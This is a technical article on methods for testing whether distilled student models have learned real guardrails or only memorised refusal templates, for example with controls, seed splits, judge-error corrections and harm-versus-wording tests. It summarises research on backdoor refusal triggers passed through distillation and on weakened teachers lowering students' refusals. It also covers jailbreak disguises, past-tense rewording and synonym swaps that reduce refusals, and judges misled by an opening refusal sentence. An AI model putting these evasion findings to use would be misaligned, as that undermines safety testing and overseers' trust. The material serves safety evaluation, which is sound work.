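# Testing whether student models internalised guardrails or memorised refusal templates

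## What a student model can learn from a teacher's refusals

Distillation means training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes the method as a way to transfer knowledge and capabilities "with minimal performance loss". Refusals can transfer too. Most commercial chat models have guardrails, which are trained tendencies to decline harmful requests, and a developer who wants the student to have them can include the teacher's refusals in the training data. It is hard to tell from the student's refusals alone whether it has acquired the guardrail or only memorised the wording of a refusal.

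A tester asks two students of the same teacher for help emptying a stranger's bank account, and both reply that they can't assist with that request. One student refuses because the request is harmful, and it would also refuse if the request were in Swahili or buried in a long story. The other was trained on hundreds of requests about other people's bank accounts, all followed by this same reply, and it gives the reply when a request looks like those. The two students can still have the same harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils) on a standard safety benchmark, because the benchmark is a fixed list of harmful requests, mostly in plain English and often close to the training examples.

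A student has *memorised a refusal template* if it produces a stock refusal when a request resembles its training examples. Its refusals should become less frequent as requests move away from those examples, even when the harm stays the same, and should also occur on harmless requests that look similar. A student has an *internalised guardrail* if its refusals depend on how harmful the request is. Its refusal rate should rise with the harm and stay roughly level when only the wording, language, format or position in the answer changes. This definition does not imply that the model understands harm or cares about it.

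Internalising a guardrail and memorising a refusal template differ by degree. Suppose a student fulfils 2% of harmful requests in familiar wording, 10% after rewording, and 45% in a language missing from its training data. It has clearly learned more than a stock refusal sentence, but less than its teacher if the teacher stays near 2% throughout. A tester can report which changes to a request weaken the refusals, and by how much, which is more useful than a yes or no.

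### What the student trains on

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, adjusting its parameters to make the example answers more probable. In a chat model, each example uses a chat template, which has special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

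Developers often compute the training loss only on the assistant's tokens, as Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) did in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* when they trained students on a teacher's responses. Training then rewards the student for giving the right answer to a request, and the student can use any feature that predicts that answer. A request's harmfulness predicts a refusal, but a few alarming words, a typical sentence length or the chat template itself may predict it just as well on the training set.

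The teacher can supply three kinds of signal. The simplest is the text of its sampled answers, which anyone with access to the teacher can collect.

Reasoning traces are the working that some models write out before they answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation led Google to hide the traces of its Gemini models. A trace that explains why a request is dangerous gives a student more to learn from than a bare refusal does, though the student may not learn it. The evidence that traces help is about capability, not refusals. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives Anthropic's figures for students of its model Claude Opus 4.8. Students trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, compared with 71.8% for students that had only summaries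 of the traces.

The richest signal is the teacher's token probabilities. Instead of seeing only the token that the teacher picked, the student sees the probability that the teacher gave to each candidate, and trains to match it. The usual measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [ P(v) / Q(v) ]

Here P is the teacher's distribution over the next token, Q is the student's, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that after some request the teacher gives probability 0.9 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.1 to one that opens an answer, while the student gives 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It is zero when the two distributions match. A single reply sampled from the teacher would most likely show only a refusal. The probabilities also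 show that the teacher had some tendency to answer, which helps indicate where its boundary lies.

### Why refusals are easy to memorise

Most answers that a student trains on differ because the questions differ, but refusals can be strikingly uniform. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the refusals by the reason they gave. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Of these 144 refusals, 72% were identical, so about a hundred different harmful requests received the same short apology. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also had a stock sentence, and it gave no reason in 77% of its refusals.

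A student that trains on such data has one sentence to learn. Once it has produced the first token or two, the rest follows almost with certainty, so nearly everything that the request can teach it bears on a single choice at the start of the answer. The easiest rule that gets this choice right on the training set need not mention harm. If every request about weapons in the data ends in a refusal and no harmless request mentions weapons, then "refuse when weapons come up" fits the data perfectly. (It also produces over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, often because they contain alarming words.)

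Students can learn more from the refusals of newer teachers. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals across all 16 models appealed to the harm or wrongness of the request, rising to 92% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the older, templated style may reflect cruder safety training. A refusal that names the particular harm at least ties the student's output to the content of the request. But a reason can also become a template if the teacher gives the same one for every request in a category, so a newer teacher lowers the risk of memorising without removing it.

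Human experts write few harmful requests because the work is slow and unpleasant, so developers use another language model to generate many synthetic variants of each original, or seed example. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a process at Apple. Experts draw up a fixed list of risk categories and write seeds for each. A language model then expands each category into related concepts, places the concepts into templates that mirror how users phrase requests, and varies the style and tone. The process produces training data for a classifier that labels requests as safe or unsafe, but a distillation developer could generate requests the same way and then collect the teacher's refusals.

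In a hypothetical example, a developer starts with 40 seeds in 8 categories of harm. Combining ten related concepts, five sentence templates and five styles turns each seed into 250 variants, for a total of 10,000 examples. This variety makes it much harder for the student to rely on exact wording, but the examples still cover only 8 categories of harm. Ilin and colleagues require concept expansion to stay within the established categories, so generating more variants would not add a ninth. A student trained on 10,000 examples can therefore look far better prepared than one trained on 40, yet be just as unprepared for a category of harm that had no seeds. The variants are also so similar that a test set drawn at random from the 10,000 would mostly repeat the training set, so testers have to keep all variants of a seed in the same set.

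Augmentation can also corrupt the labels. Ilin and colleagues treat the label on every generated example as weak until they have cleaned the data. When they rewarded their generator only for producing examples that were difficult for the classifier, it began to write unsafe text where the prompt called for safe text, and vice versa. In a distillation set, if a variant of a harmful seed request is harmless but keeps the seed's refusal, it teaches the student to refuse a harmless request. If the developer attaches the same stock sentence to all 10,000 requests, only the requests vary, and the student still has just one refusal sentence to learn.

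### Which behaviours survive distillation

Researchers have long suspected that student models copy a teacher's manner more readily than its substance. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues argued that models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers had acquired its style but little of its factual ability. Those models are now far out of date, and the argument was not about refusals.

The October 2026 study by Mansurov and colleagues bears more directly on the question because it compares what students learn from sampled text with what they learn from token probabilities. The researchers created teachers by giving small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The trigger was an arbitrary word, a number or a few common words, and the behaviour was one fixed refusal sentence. The teachers refused at least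 98.5% of triggered prompts and answered nearly everything else. The researchers then trained students on material without triggers, using either the teachers' responses to 3,000 ordinary questions or, in a separate condition, 3,000 sequences of numbers. Some students trained only on the sampled text, while others trained to match the teacher's token probabilities.

Students trained on the teacher's sampled text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19% refused by models that had not been distilled. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities refused 20.47% on average, with a rate of 31.03% when the training data came from ordinary questions and 9.91% when it came from number sequences. The highest rate was 85.5%, in a Gemma student with four billion parameters. When the teachers had trained on questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems,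 their students' average GPQA score rose from 26.25% to 31.06% with training on sampled answers to ordinary questions, and by the same amount with training on the probabilities.

The experiment shows that a refusal habit can be strong in the teacher and almost absent in the student on the same questions, depending on the training signal. It does not show that students cannot learn a guardrail from text. The sampled text contained no triggered refusals for the students to imitate, whereas developers who distil safety behaviour normally include refusals on purpose. The triggered requests were also harmless, and most conditions rest on a single training run. A tester who finds weak refusals should find out which signal the student was trained on.

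The students refused in different words from the teacher. A search for the teacher's exact sentence scored every student at 0%, including one that a judge model (a second language model used to classify replies) scored at 85.5%. Some students gave generic safety apologies, some claimed not to understand the question, and some invented a reason, for example by treating the trigger as a typing error. In three of the conditions with the larger Qwen student, 14 of 60 refusals named the trigger itself as the problem. These refusals were fluent, varied and apparently reasoned, but none had anything to do with harm. To judge whether a student has internalised a guardrail, it is therefore better to look at which requests it refuses than at whether its refusals use new wording or state a reason.

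Training on a teacher's sampled text can also make a student refuse less. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained students only on answers to harmless requests, written by teachers whose refusals the researchers had weakened. On 100 harmful test requests, the Qwen2.5 student of the most weakened teacher had a harmful compliance rate of 60%, compared with 6% for a control student whose teacher was intact. For Llama-2 the rates were 33% and 2%, though the most weakened Llama-2 teacher also produced a fair amount of broken text.

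This seems to contradict the backdoor result, since the text showed no sign of the behaviour in either case. Mansurov and colleagues suggest a difference that could explain both results. A broad change in the teacher shifts its choice of tokens at many points, even in harmless answers, and a student can absorb that shift, but a behaviour tied to a rare trigger leaves the teacher's ordinary text unchanged. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in models and methods, and neither tests it on the other's case. In practice, the finding of König and colleagues means that reading the training data is no substitute for testing the student.

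### The claim that copied models lose their safeguards

Much of the public interest in these questions comes from distillation without permission from the teacher's developer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It wrote that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", referring to protections against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), it instead wrote that such models "have, in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards".

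The February sentence is a prediction about what distillation does to a student, while the October sentence describes what companies have released. The October sentence could be true even if distillation preserved guardrails perfectly, because the companies might have removed them afterwards or never tried to build any. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. Such data probably contains few refusals, in which case a copied model would have had little chance to memorise a refusal template, let alone internalise a guardrail. Training on harmless answers also doesn't necessarily destroy the refusals a student already had. König and colleagues' control students trained on such answers from intact teachers and still fulfilled only 2% and 6% of harmful requests.

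Anthropic is an interested party because it sells the models it accuses others of copying, and the February post uses the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the company also published a policy paper on distillation during President Trump's visit to China in May, and urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before restricting anything. These interests don't make the claims false, but the February post reports no refusal tests on the models it names, and such tests are feasible on any copied model that is open to the public. Measuring how often the released models comply with harmful requests would provide direct evidence for or against the October statement. The February prediction is about cause, so checking it also requires running the same tests on each laboratory's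 starting model, as it was before distillation.

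## Choosing comparison models, test splits and scoring

A student's refusal rate means little without other models' results on the same test. Five comparison models are useful, and each rules out a different explanation for the student's result.

The teacher's refusals show what the student could have learned from it. If the teacher fulfils 20% of the harmful requests in a test, a student that also fulfils 20% has lost nothing in distillation. The student before distillation is the model the developer started from, and refusals that model already gave can't be credited to the teacher. The pretrained base is an earlier version of the same model, trained to predict text but not to act as a chat assistant. It shows how much refusing comes from pretraining alone.

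The tester has to train two further models. One is a student distilled on the same data without the refusals, which lets the tester measure the effect of the rest of the data. König and colleagues found that training on harmless answers can change how often a student refuses, so a comparison with the starting model can't separate that change from the effect of the teacher's refusals. The tester removes the harmful requests along with their refusals, then adds harmless examples so that this student trains for as long as the one being tested.

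The template control is a student that the tester trains with the same requests and settings as the real student, but with one fixed refusal sentence in place of every refusal the teacher wrote. Its results show what memorising a template looks like on each test.

The figures below are hypothetical. They give the share of requests that each model refuses.

| Model | Harmful, variants of training seeds | Harmful, new seeds | Harmless |
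|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 98% | 97% | 4% |
| Distilled student | 97% | 85% | 6% |
| Template control | 97% | 60% | 21% |
| Student distilled without refusals | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| Student before distillation | 62% | 58% | 3% |
| Pretrained base | 45% | 41% | 3% |

On variants of the training seeds, the student and the template control both score 97%. On new seeds the student scores 85%, which is 25 points above the control and 12 below the teacher, so it has learned a good deal more than a template. The teacher's refusals account for 38 of those 85 points, since the same distillation without them gives 47%. Comparing the student with the starting model would have put their contribution at only 27 points, because the harmless part of the data weakened the refusal behaviour the student started with.

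*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a general argument for such controls. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures, and a failed attack is evidence of safety only if the same attack would have worked on an unsafe model. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, one failed attempt provides log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits, of evidence that the model is safe. If the success rates are 90% and 85%, five failed attempts together provide only 2.92 bits. The paper does not discuss refusal templates, but its reasoning applies to them. If the template control does as well as the student on a test, that test cannot detect memorisation.

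The template control may not memorise. A model trained on a fixed refusal sentence still learns when to refuse, and if the requests are varied enough, the easiest rule to learn may be to refuse harmful ones. If the control passes every test, this suggests that the uniform wording in the training data did little to stop the model learning that rule. The tester then has no example of memorisation to compare the student with.

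### Why a refusing student proves little by itself

The pretrained base is a useful comparison model because it may already refuse many harmful requests, despite having had no safety training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) sent 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. A student built on such a base could refuse nearly half of harmful requests without having learned anything from its teacher.

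The base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. Developers also filter pretraining text and add synthetic examples to it, which makes base models more like chat models. Neither explanation fits LLaMA 1 well. Its web data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests, often in short, blunt statements unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version.

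Refusal rates also vary a great deal among base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests and the chat version 98%. A comment under the post by Kissane and colleagues reports that an older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of requests in a plain question-and-answer format, but all of them when the prompt opened with a description of a helpful and polite assistant. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when prompted with Gemma's own chat template, so the researchers changed the labels that mark the speakers. A tester should find a format in which the base model answers harmless questions sensibly, and run every comparison model in both that format and its usual one.

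Both studies also looked for a refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks whether it will refuse. They computed it by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Kissane and colleagues found that the chat models' direction also controlled refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, where adding it raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. They concluded that chat training had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism. The evidence from LLaMA 1 was less clear. Du and colleagues tested the transfer from base to chat model instead. Adding the Llama base's direction to the chat model made it refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse all of them, so chat training had apparently built something new. How much of a guardrail exists before distillation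 therefore depends on the model, and published figures for another base can't replace a test of the student's own.

### Splitting by seed example and harm category

Test requests have to differ from the training requests in ways that prevent a student model from passing by memorisation. A random split doesn't achieve this. In the earlier example of 40 seeds with 250 variants each, setting aside a random tenth for testing leaves about 224 variants of each test request's seed in the training set.

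The developer should assign whole seeds to training or testing before generating any variants. Two seeds may still produce nearly identical requests, so it is worth searching for close matches across the split and deleting them.

A student that refuses new seeds from a familiar category may have learned only a narrow rule, such as refusing any request about fraud. The developer can therefore also keep two of the eight harm categories out of training. The tester then has three sets of harmful requests: new variants of training seeds, new seeds in training categories, and requests from new categories. If refusal rates drop on new seeds, this suggests the student memorised wording. If they hold on new seeds but drop on new categories, the student has probably learned something about particular harms that does not extend to others. Two categories are a small sample of possible harms, but repeating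 the training with a different pair held out shows how much the result depends on which categories were chosen.

A category that is absent from the distillation data may still have appeared in the starting model's safety training. The student distilled without refusals shows how much of that earlier training remains after distillation.

Leaks also occur through the tools testers use to build a test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how eight open models respond to disguised harmful requests. They tuned the disguises on about 15 requests kept out of the final test, and they planned to exclude any model that had helped to write the disguised requests. But after the run they discovered that one of the eight, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, had generated prompts for one of the attacks. A written list of every model and request used to build a test,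 checked before the run, would catch such an overlap.

### How much information the test requests carry

Variants of one seed tend to succeed or fail together, so a set of 400 requests may hold much less information than its size suggests. The standard correction, which Kaur recommends for tests built from paraphrases, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants per seed, and ρ is the within-seed correlation. ρ is 0 if two variants of a seed are no more alike in outcome than any two requests, and 1 if a model treats all variants of each seed the same way. The effective sample size is the number of requests divided by the design effect.

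With 40 seeds, 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 400 requests give about as much information as 73 independent ones. Suppose a student refuses 90% of the 400. If the requests were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or about 3 percentage points. The correlation multiplies that margin by √5.5, to about 7 points, so the student's true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 97%.

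Generating more variants of the same seeds barely helps. With 250 variants of each of 40 seeds, the design effect is 125.5, so the 10,000 requests provide about as much information as 80 independent ones. Adding new seeds helps far more, because 400 seeds with one request each would provide as much information as 400 independent requests.

Correlations between related questions can be well above 0.5. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark that turns each of its rules into about 45 questions, the within-rule correlation averaged 0.896 across 30 models. This gave a design effect of about 40 and increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found smaller and more varied effects. Correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another, and nearly doubled it on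 a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages. Testers should estimate the correlation from their own results and report the number of seeds alongside the number of requests.

The correction needs care when failures are rare. If a student fulfils none of 400 independent harmful requests, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its harmful compliance rate is about 0.7%. If the variants of each seed always succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to 40 independent requests and the limit is about 7%. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, so they have to take it from another model or report both limits. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for such limits, because the formula assumes a whole number of independent trials. A model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial,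 is better.

Comparisons between models can be more precise, because the same requests tend to be hard for all of them. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question before computing the error. When each seed has several variants, the tester can average the seed's results for the student and for the template control, subtract one average from the other, and treat the 40 differences as 40 observations.

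### Two rates, and what counts as compliance

A tester has to report both the harmful compliance rate and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A student that refuses everything has a perfect harmful compliance rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

Each change made to the harmful requests should also be made to harmless ones. In the study by Maple and colleagues, disguising the harmful requests raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses when the requests were disguised. Maple and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that these models may have been refusing because of the disguise itself. Harmless requests in the same disguise would help show whether they were. Ready-made sets such as XSTest, which contains harmless requests with alarming words,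 cover only some of what is needed.

The labels on the requests are also worth checking, because a student model that answers an innocuous request labelled harmful has not failed a safety test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that many were innocuous, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break the relevant company policy for only one of ten requests in the set's political category.

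Many answers are neither refusals nor full compliance. A student may apologise and then help, or give half of what the user asked for. Maple and colleagues handle this by scoring each answer twice from 0 to 2, once for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and once for whether it gives practical help. An answer that condemns an act but explains how to do it scores 0 for acceptance and 2 for help.

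Scoring partial answers requires a choice between measuring willingness and measuring usefulness. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate answers on a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted partial compliance and above as harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work, as long as the model had tried to comply. StrongREJECT, a widely used automated scorer, gives more weight to how specific and convincing an answer is. Willingness is the better main measure for a guardrail because students are usually less capable than their teachers, and a usefulness score would make a student that tries to comply but fails look safer than it is.

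Incoherent answers need a separate category. A student damaged by training may produce broken text in reply to both harmful and harmless requests. This text neither refuses nor helps, so counting it as safe would overstate the student's safety, and counting it as compliance would overstate the danger. If incoherent answers are also common on harmless requests, the harmful compliance rate is weak evidence about the guardrail.

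### Phrase matching and model judges

The simplest way to score answers is phrase matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if its opening contains an expression such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry", and as compliance otherwise. Kissane et al. and Du et al. scored refusals this way, so their percentages are approximate. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a phrase-matching judge agreed with the majority label of three experts on only 56% of 300 examples. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports dropping keyword matching after it made frequent errors in pilot runs.

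Phrase matching is a poor way to distinguish guardrails from templates because its errors favour the template. It gives full marks to a student that always refuses with the stock sentence, but may give none to one that declines in its own words, as happened with Mansurov and colleagues' students. It also counts an apology followed by full compliance as safe.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how such errors distort a comparison:

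measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true harmful compliance rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of compliant answers that the judge labels as compliant, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of all other answers that it labels as compliant. Suppose a student and a template control each fulfil 10% of harmful requests, and a judge that uses phrase matching correctly labels every compliant answer. It also recognises all of the control's refusals but misses 30% of the student's, because they use other words. The control's measured rate is 10%, and the student's is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37%. The student therefore appears nearly four times as likely to comply, although the true rates are equal.

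The problem remains even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both systems. In an example from the same paper, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems that truly comply half of the time, but the expected compliance rates it reports are 60% and 46%, because it overcounts compliance for one system and undercounts it for the other.

Model judges don't depend on particular phrases, but some are much more accurate than others. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six automated scorers on the same human-labelled answers. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal before it rates the content, agreed on 89.5%. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse, especially on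 a second set that left out refusals and so held mostly ambiguous answers. On that set, more than a third of the answers that one of these judges flagged as successful attacks were not successful according to the human labels. The research group behind JADES also built the 400-answer set, which may have favoured JADES, but JADES came first on the second set as well.

An opening refusal sentence can also mislead a model judge. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) added one to the start of harmful answers that judges had correctly identified. Three small general-purpose judge models then changed their verdict to safe in 39% to 88% of cases, compared with 0.4% for a classifier trained specifically to recognise harmful answers. The general-purpose judges were weak by current standards, and two of their three results rest on only 47 and 16 answers. Still, the same error would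 hide a half-memorised template, in which a student says it can't assist and then assists. In Gao's audit, the refusal sentence also misled a human annotator in two of 80 cases.

Using several judges does not reliably correct scoring errors. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels and found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. Their judges were on average little better than chance, but this result covers only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which are harder to judge than a typical sample. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model provided less information than two independent ratings.

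Testers therefore need people to read a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include answers that the judge called safe as well as those it flagged, from every comparison model and, in a multilingual test, every language. It yields separate error rates for each model, and rearranging the formula then corrects the measured rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

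For the student in the example, (0.37 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) recovers the true 10%. The correction depends on how accurately TPR and FPR are estimated, and those estimates come from a limited sample. When the two rates are close, small errors in either produce large errors in the result, and the only real solution is a better judge.

### Repeated answers and repeated training

A student model usually samples its tokens at random, so it can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, reports that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Averaging the scores of several answers to each request reduces this noise. In an example by Miller, four answers per question halve the variance of the final score, but further answers can reduce it by at most two-thirds in total, because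 the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against making a model's sampling less random just to get steadier scores, since that changes the behaviour under test.

The average rate of harmful answers over several attempts is different from the chance that at least one answer is harmful. If a model complies with probability p each time, the chance of at least one compliant answer in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, a number of attempts that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a published study, that chance is 98%. When they sent the 160 requests described above to Llama 2 7B Chat without any disguise, 83% received at least one answer judged successful in 50 attempts with highly random sampling. Both measures are legitimate, since the average describes a typical reply and the chance of at least one success describes the risk from a persistent user. A comparison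 between student and control is valid only if both are scored with the same measure and the same K.

Two students trained on the same data with the same settings can differ because the examples came in a different random order. Testers can't measure this variation by collecting more answers or adding test requests. Suppose three such students have harmful compliance rates of 8%, 12% and 19%. Their mean is 13%, and the 95% margin of error, using the t-distribution for three observations, is about 14 points either side. A tester who only wants to know whether one student is safe to release can ignore this variation and test that student thoroughly. But a claim that a distillation method produces internalised guardrails covers all the students the method might produce, so testing it requires several training runs of both the student and the template control.

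## Testing whether refusals follow harm or alarming words

Harmful requests usually contain alarming words and harmless ones usually don't, so a student that refuses any request containing such words will do well on most safety benchmarks. To find out whether its refusals depend on the words or the harm, a tester has to vary each while holding the other constant.

### Rewording one request several ways

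A paraphrase test compares the student's decisions on several versions of each request that mean the same thing. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built such a test from harmless requests that look risky. They took 2,000 seed requests from existing benchmarks and generated five versions of each by swapping words, changing the formality, making keywords milder or harsher, or rewriting the whole sentence. An automatic filter removed versions that were spelled almost the same as their seed or were too far from it in meaning. To measure closeness in meaning, the filter compared sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a sentence is about, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.60.

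That is a weak check, because two requests on the same topic can pass it while asking for different things. Rewording a harmful request may remove the harm, and the test would then count a correct answer as a failure. The tester should therefore check harm separately, for example by judging what a fully cooperative answer would give the user. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) labels requests this way, separating those that call for something usable, such as a procedure, from those that call only for an opinion or explanation. Two OpenAI models agreed on the labels for 92.0% of 2,490 requests. Two models from different developers agreed on only 75.9% of 399, so people should read at least the reworded requests on which the model judges disagree.

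The tester then scores consistency for each request, because an average over all versions can hide inconsistency. Suppose two students each receive 100 harmful requests in five versions, and each refuses 80% of the 500 prompts. Student A refuses all five versions of 80 requests and none of the other 20. Student B refuses four of the five versions of every request. Student A makes the same decision on any two versions of a request, while Student B does so for 6 of the 10 possible pairs. A user who tried all five versions would get help from Student A on 20 requests and from Student B on all 100. Student A seems to have gaps in the harms it covers, while Student B's refusals depend on wording.

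Some of Student B's inconsistency may come from random sampling, as *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found for repeated runs of the same prompt. The tester should therefore send each version several times unchanged. If Student B makes the same decision in 95% of pairs of identical prompts, rewording accounts for the drop from 95% to 60%.

Models with nearly the same refusal rate can differ widely in consistency. In the test by Anonto and colleagues, Mistral 7B refused 4.65% of the prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%. By the researchers' measure, 40.88% of Mistral's refusals conflicted severely with similar prompts that it had accepted, compared with 0.40% of Qwen's. The measure combines differences in token embeddings, token probabilities and how predictable each text is to the model, so it is not a rate of changed decisions and is harder to interpret than simple agreement between versions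 of a prompt.

### How much a single word or a change of grammar can do

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that a model had refused, found the word that contributed most to each refusal, and replaced it with a synonym that had no association with harm. Across eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an unimportant word in the same requests changed the rate by at most 2 points. This second replacement is a useful control for any paraphrase test because it shows how much of the change comes from simply editing the request.

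The same kind of synonym replacement lowered refusals of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points. But a safety classifier's harmfulness score for the answers rose by at most 0.04, so many of the answers that replaced refusals probably gave little dangerous help. The researchers used two model judges, but no people, to check that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

They also found that models differ in which words they react to. The models' rankings of the vocabulary correlated with one another at between 0.29 and 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. A list of alarming words that a tester writes from intuition, or takes from a study of another model, may therefore miss words that the student has learned to refuse. The student's training data are a better source, because a tester can find the words that appear much more often in refused requests than in answered ones.

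Grammatical form also affects refusals. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported that models of the time often answered harmful requests when they were rephrased in the past tense. *Mood Matters* (2026) compared grammatical forms such as commands, statements and conditionals. Commands and statements had the highest refusal rates for both harmful requests (100% and 98%) and harmless ones (25% and 30%). A paraphrase test should include several grammatical forms, in the same proportions for harmful and harmless requests.

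### Crossing harm with wording

A paraphrase test of harmful requests cannot identify a student that refuses everything, because that student would refuse every paraphrase. The two-by-two test adds harmless requests and sorts all the requests by whether they are harmful and whether their wording is alarming. The invented example below shows the share of requests in each group that a student refuses.

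| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 40% |
| Harmless | 60% | 3% |

The harm effect is the average difference that harm makes when the wording stays the same, and the wording effect is the average difference that wording makes when the harm stays the same:

harm effect = [(95 − 60) + (40 − 3)] / 2 = 36 points

wording effect = [(95 − 40) + (60 − 3)] / 2 = 56 points

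This is the pattern of a student that has learned a template. Harm affects its refusals, but alarming words affect them more. Suppose its teacher refuses 98% of harmful requests with alarming wording and 94% of those with plain wording. For harmless requests, the rates are 10% with alarming wording and 2% with plain wording. The teacher's harm effect is then 90 points and its wording effect is 6.

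An ordinary evaluation would hardly distinguish the student from the teacher. It usually combines a benchmark of harmful requests in alarming words with a set of everyday harmless requests, so it covers only two of the four cells. The student refuses 95% of these harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones, and the teacher refuses 98% and 2%.

The other two cells decide which effect is larger. Subtracting the wording effect from the harm effect cancels the two familiar cells and leaves

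harm effect − wording effect = (harmful, plain) − (harmless, alarming)

The difference between the harm and wording effects is 40 − 60 = −20 points for the student and 94 − 10 = 84 points for the teacher. With 100 independent requests in each cell, the student's two effects each have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, and the difference between them has a margin of about 14. A tester with a limited budget should therefore put most of the requests into the two mixed cells. If the four versions come from the same seed, the seeds are again the observations.

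The averages can mislead when refusal rates are close to 0% or 100%. If a student refuses every harmful request, plain wording has no visible effect on those refusals, but a slightly harder set of requests might reveal one. A student that fulfils most harmful requests will have small harm and wording effects even if it has learned no template. Testers should therefore report all four refusal rates as well as the two effects, and compare the rates with those of the template control.

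### Filling the four cells

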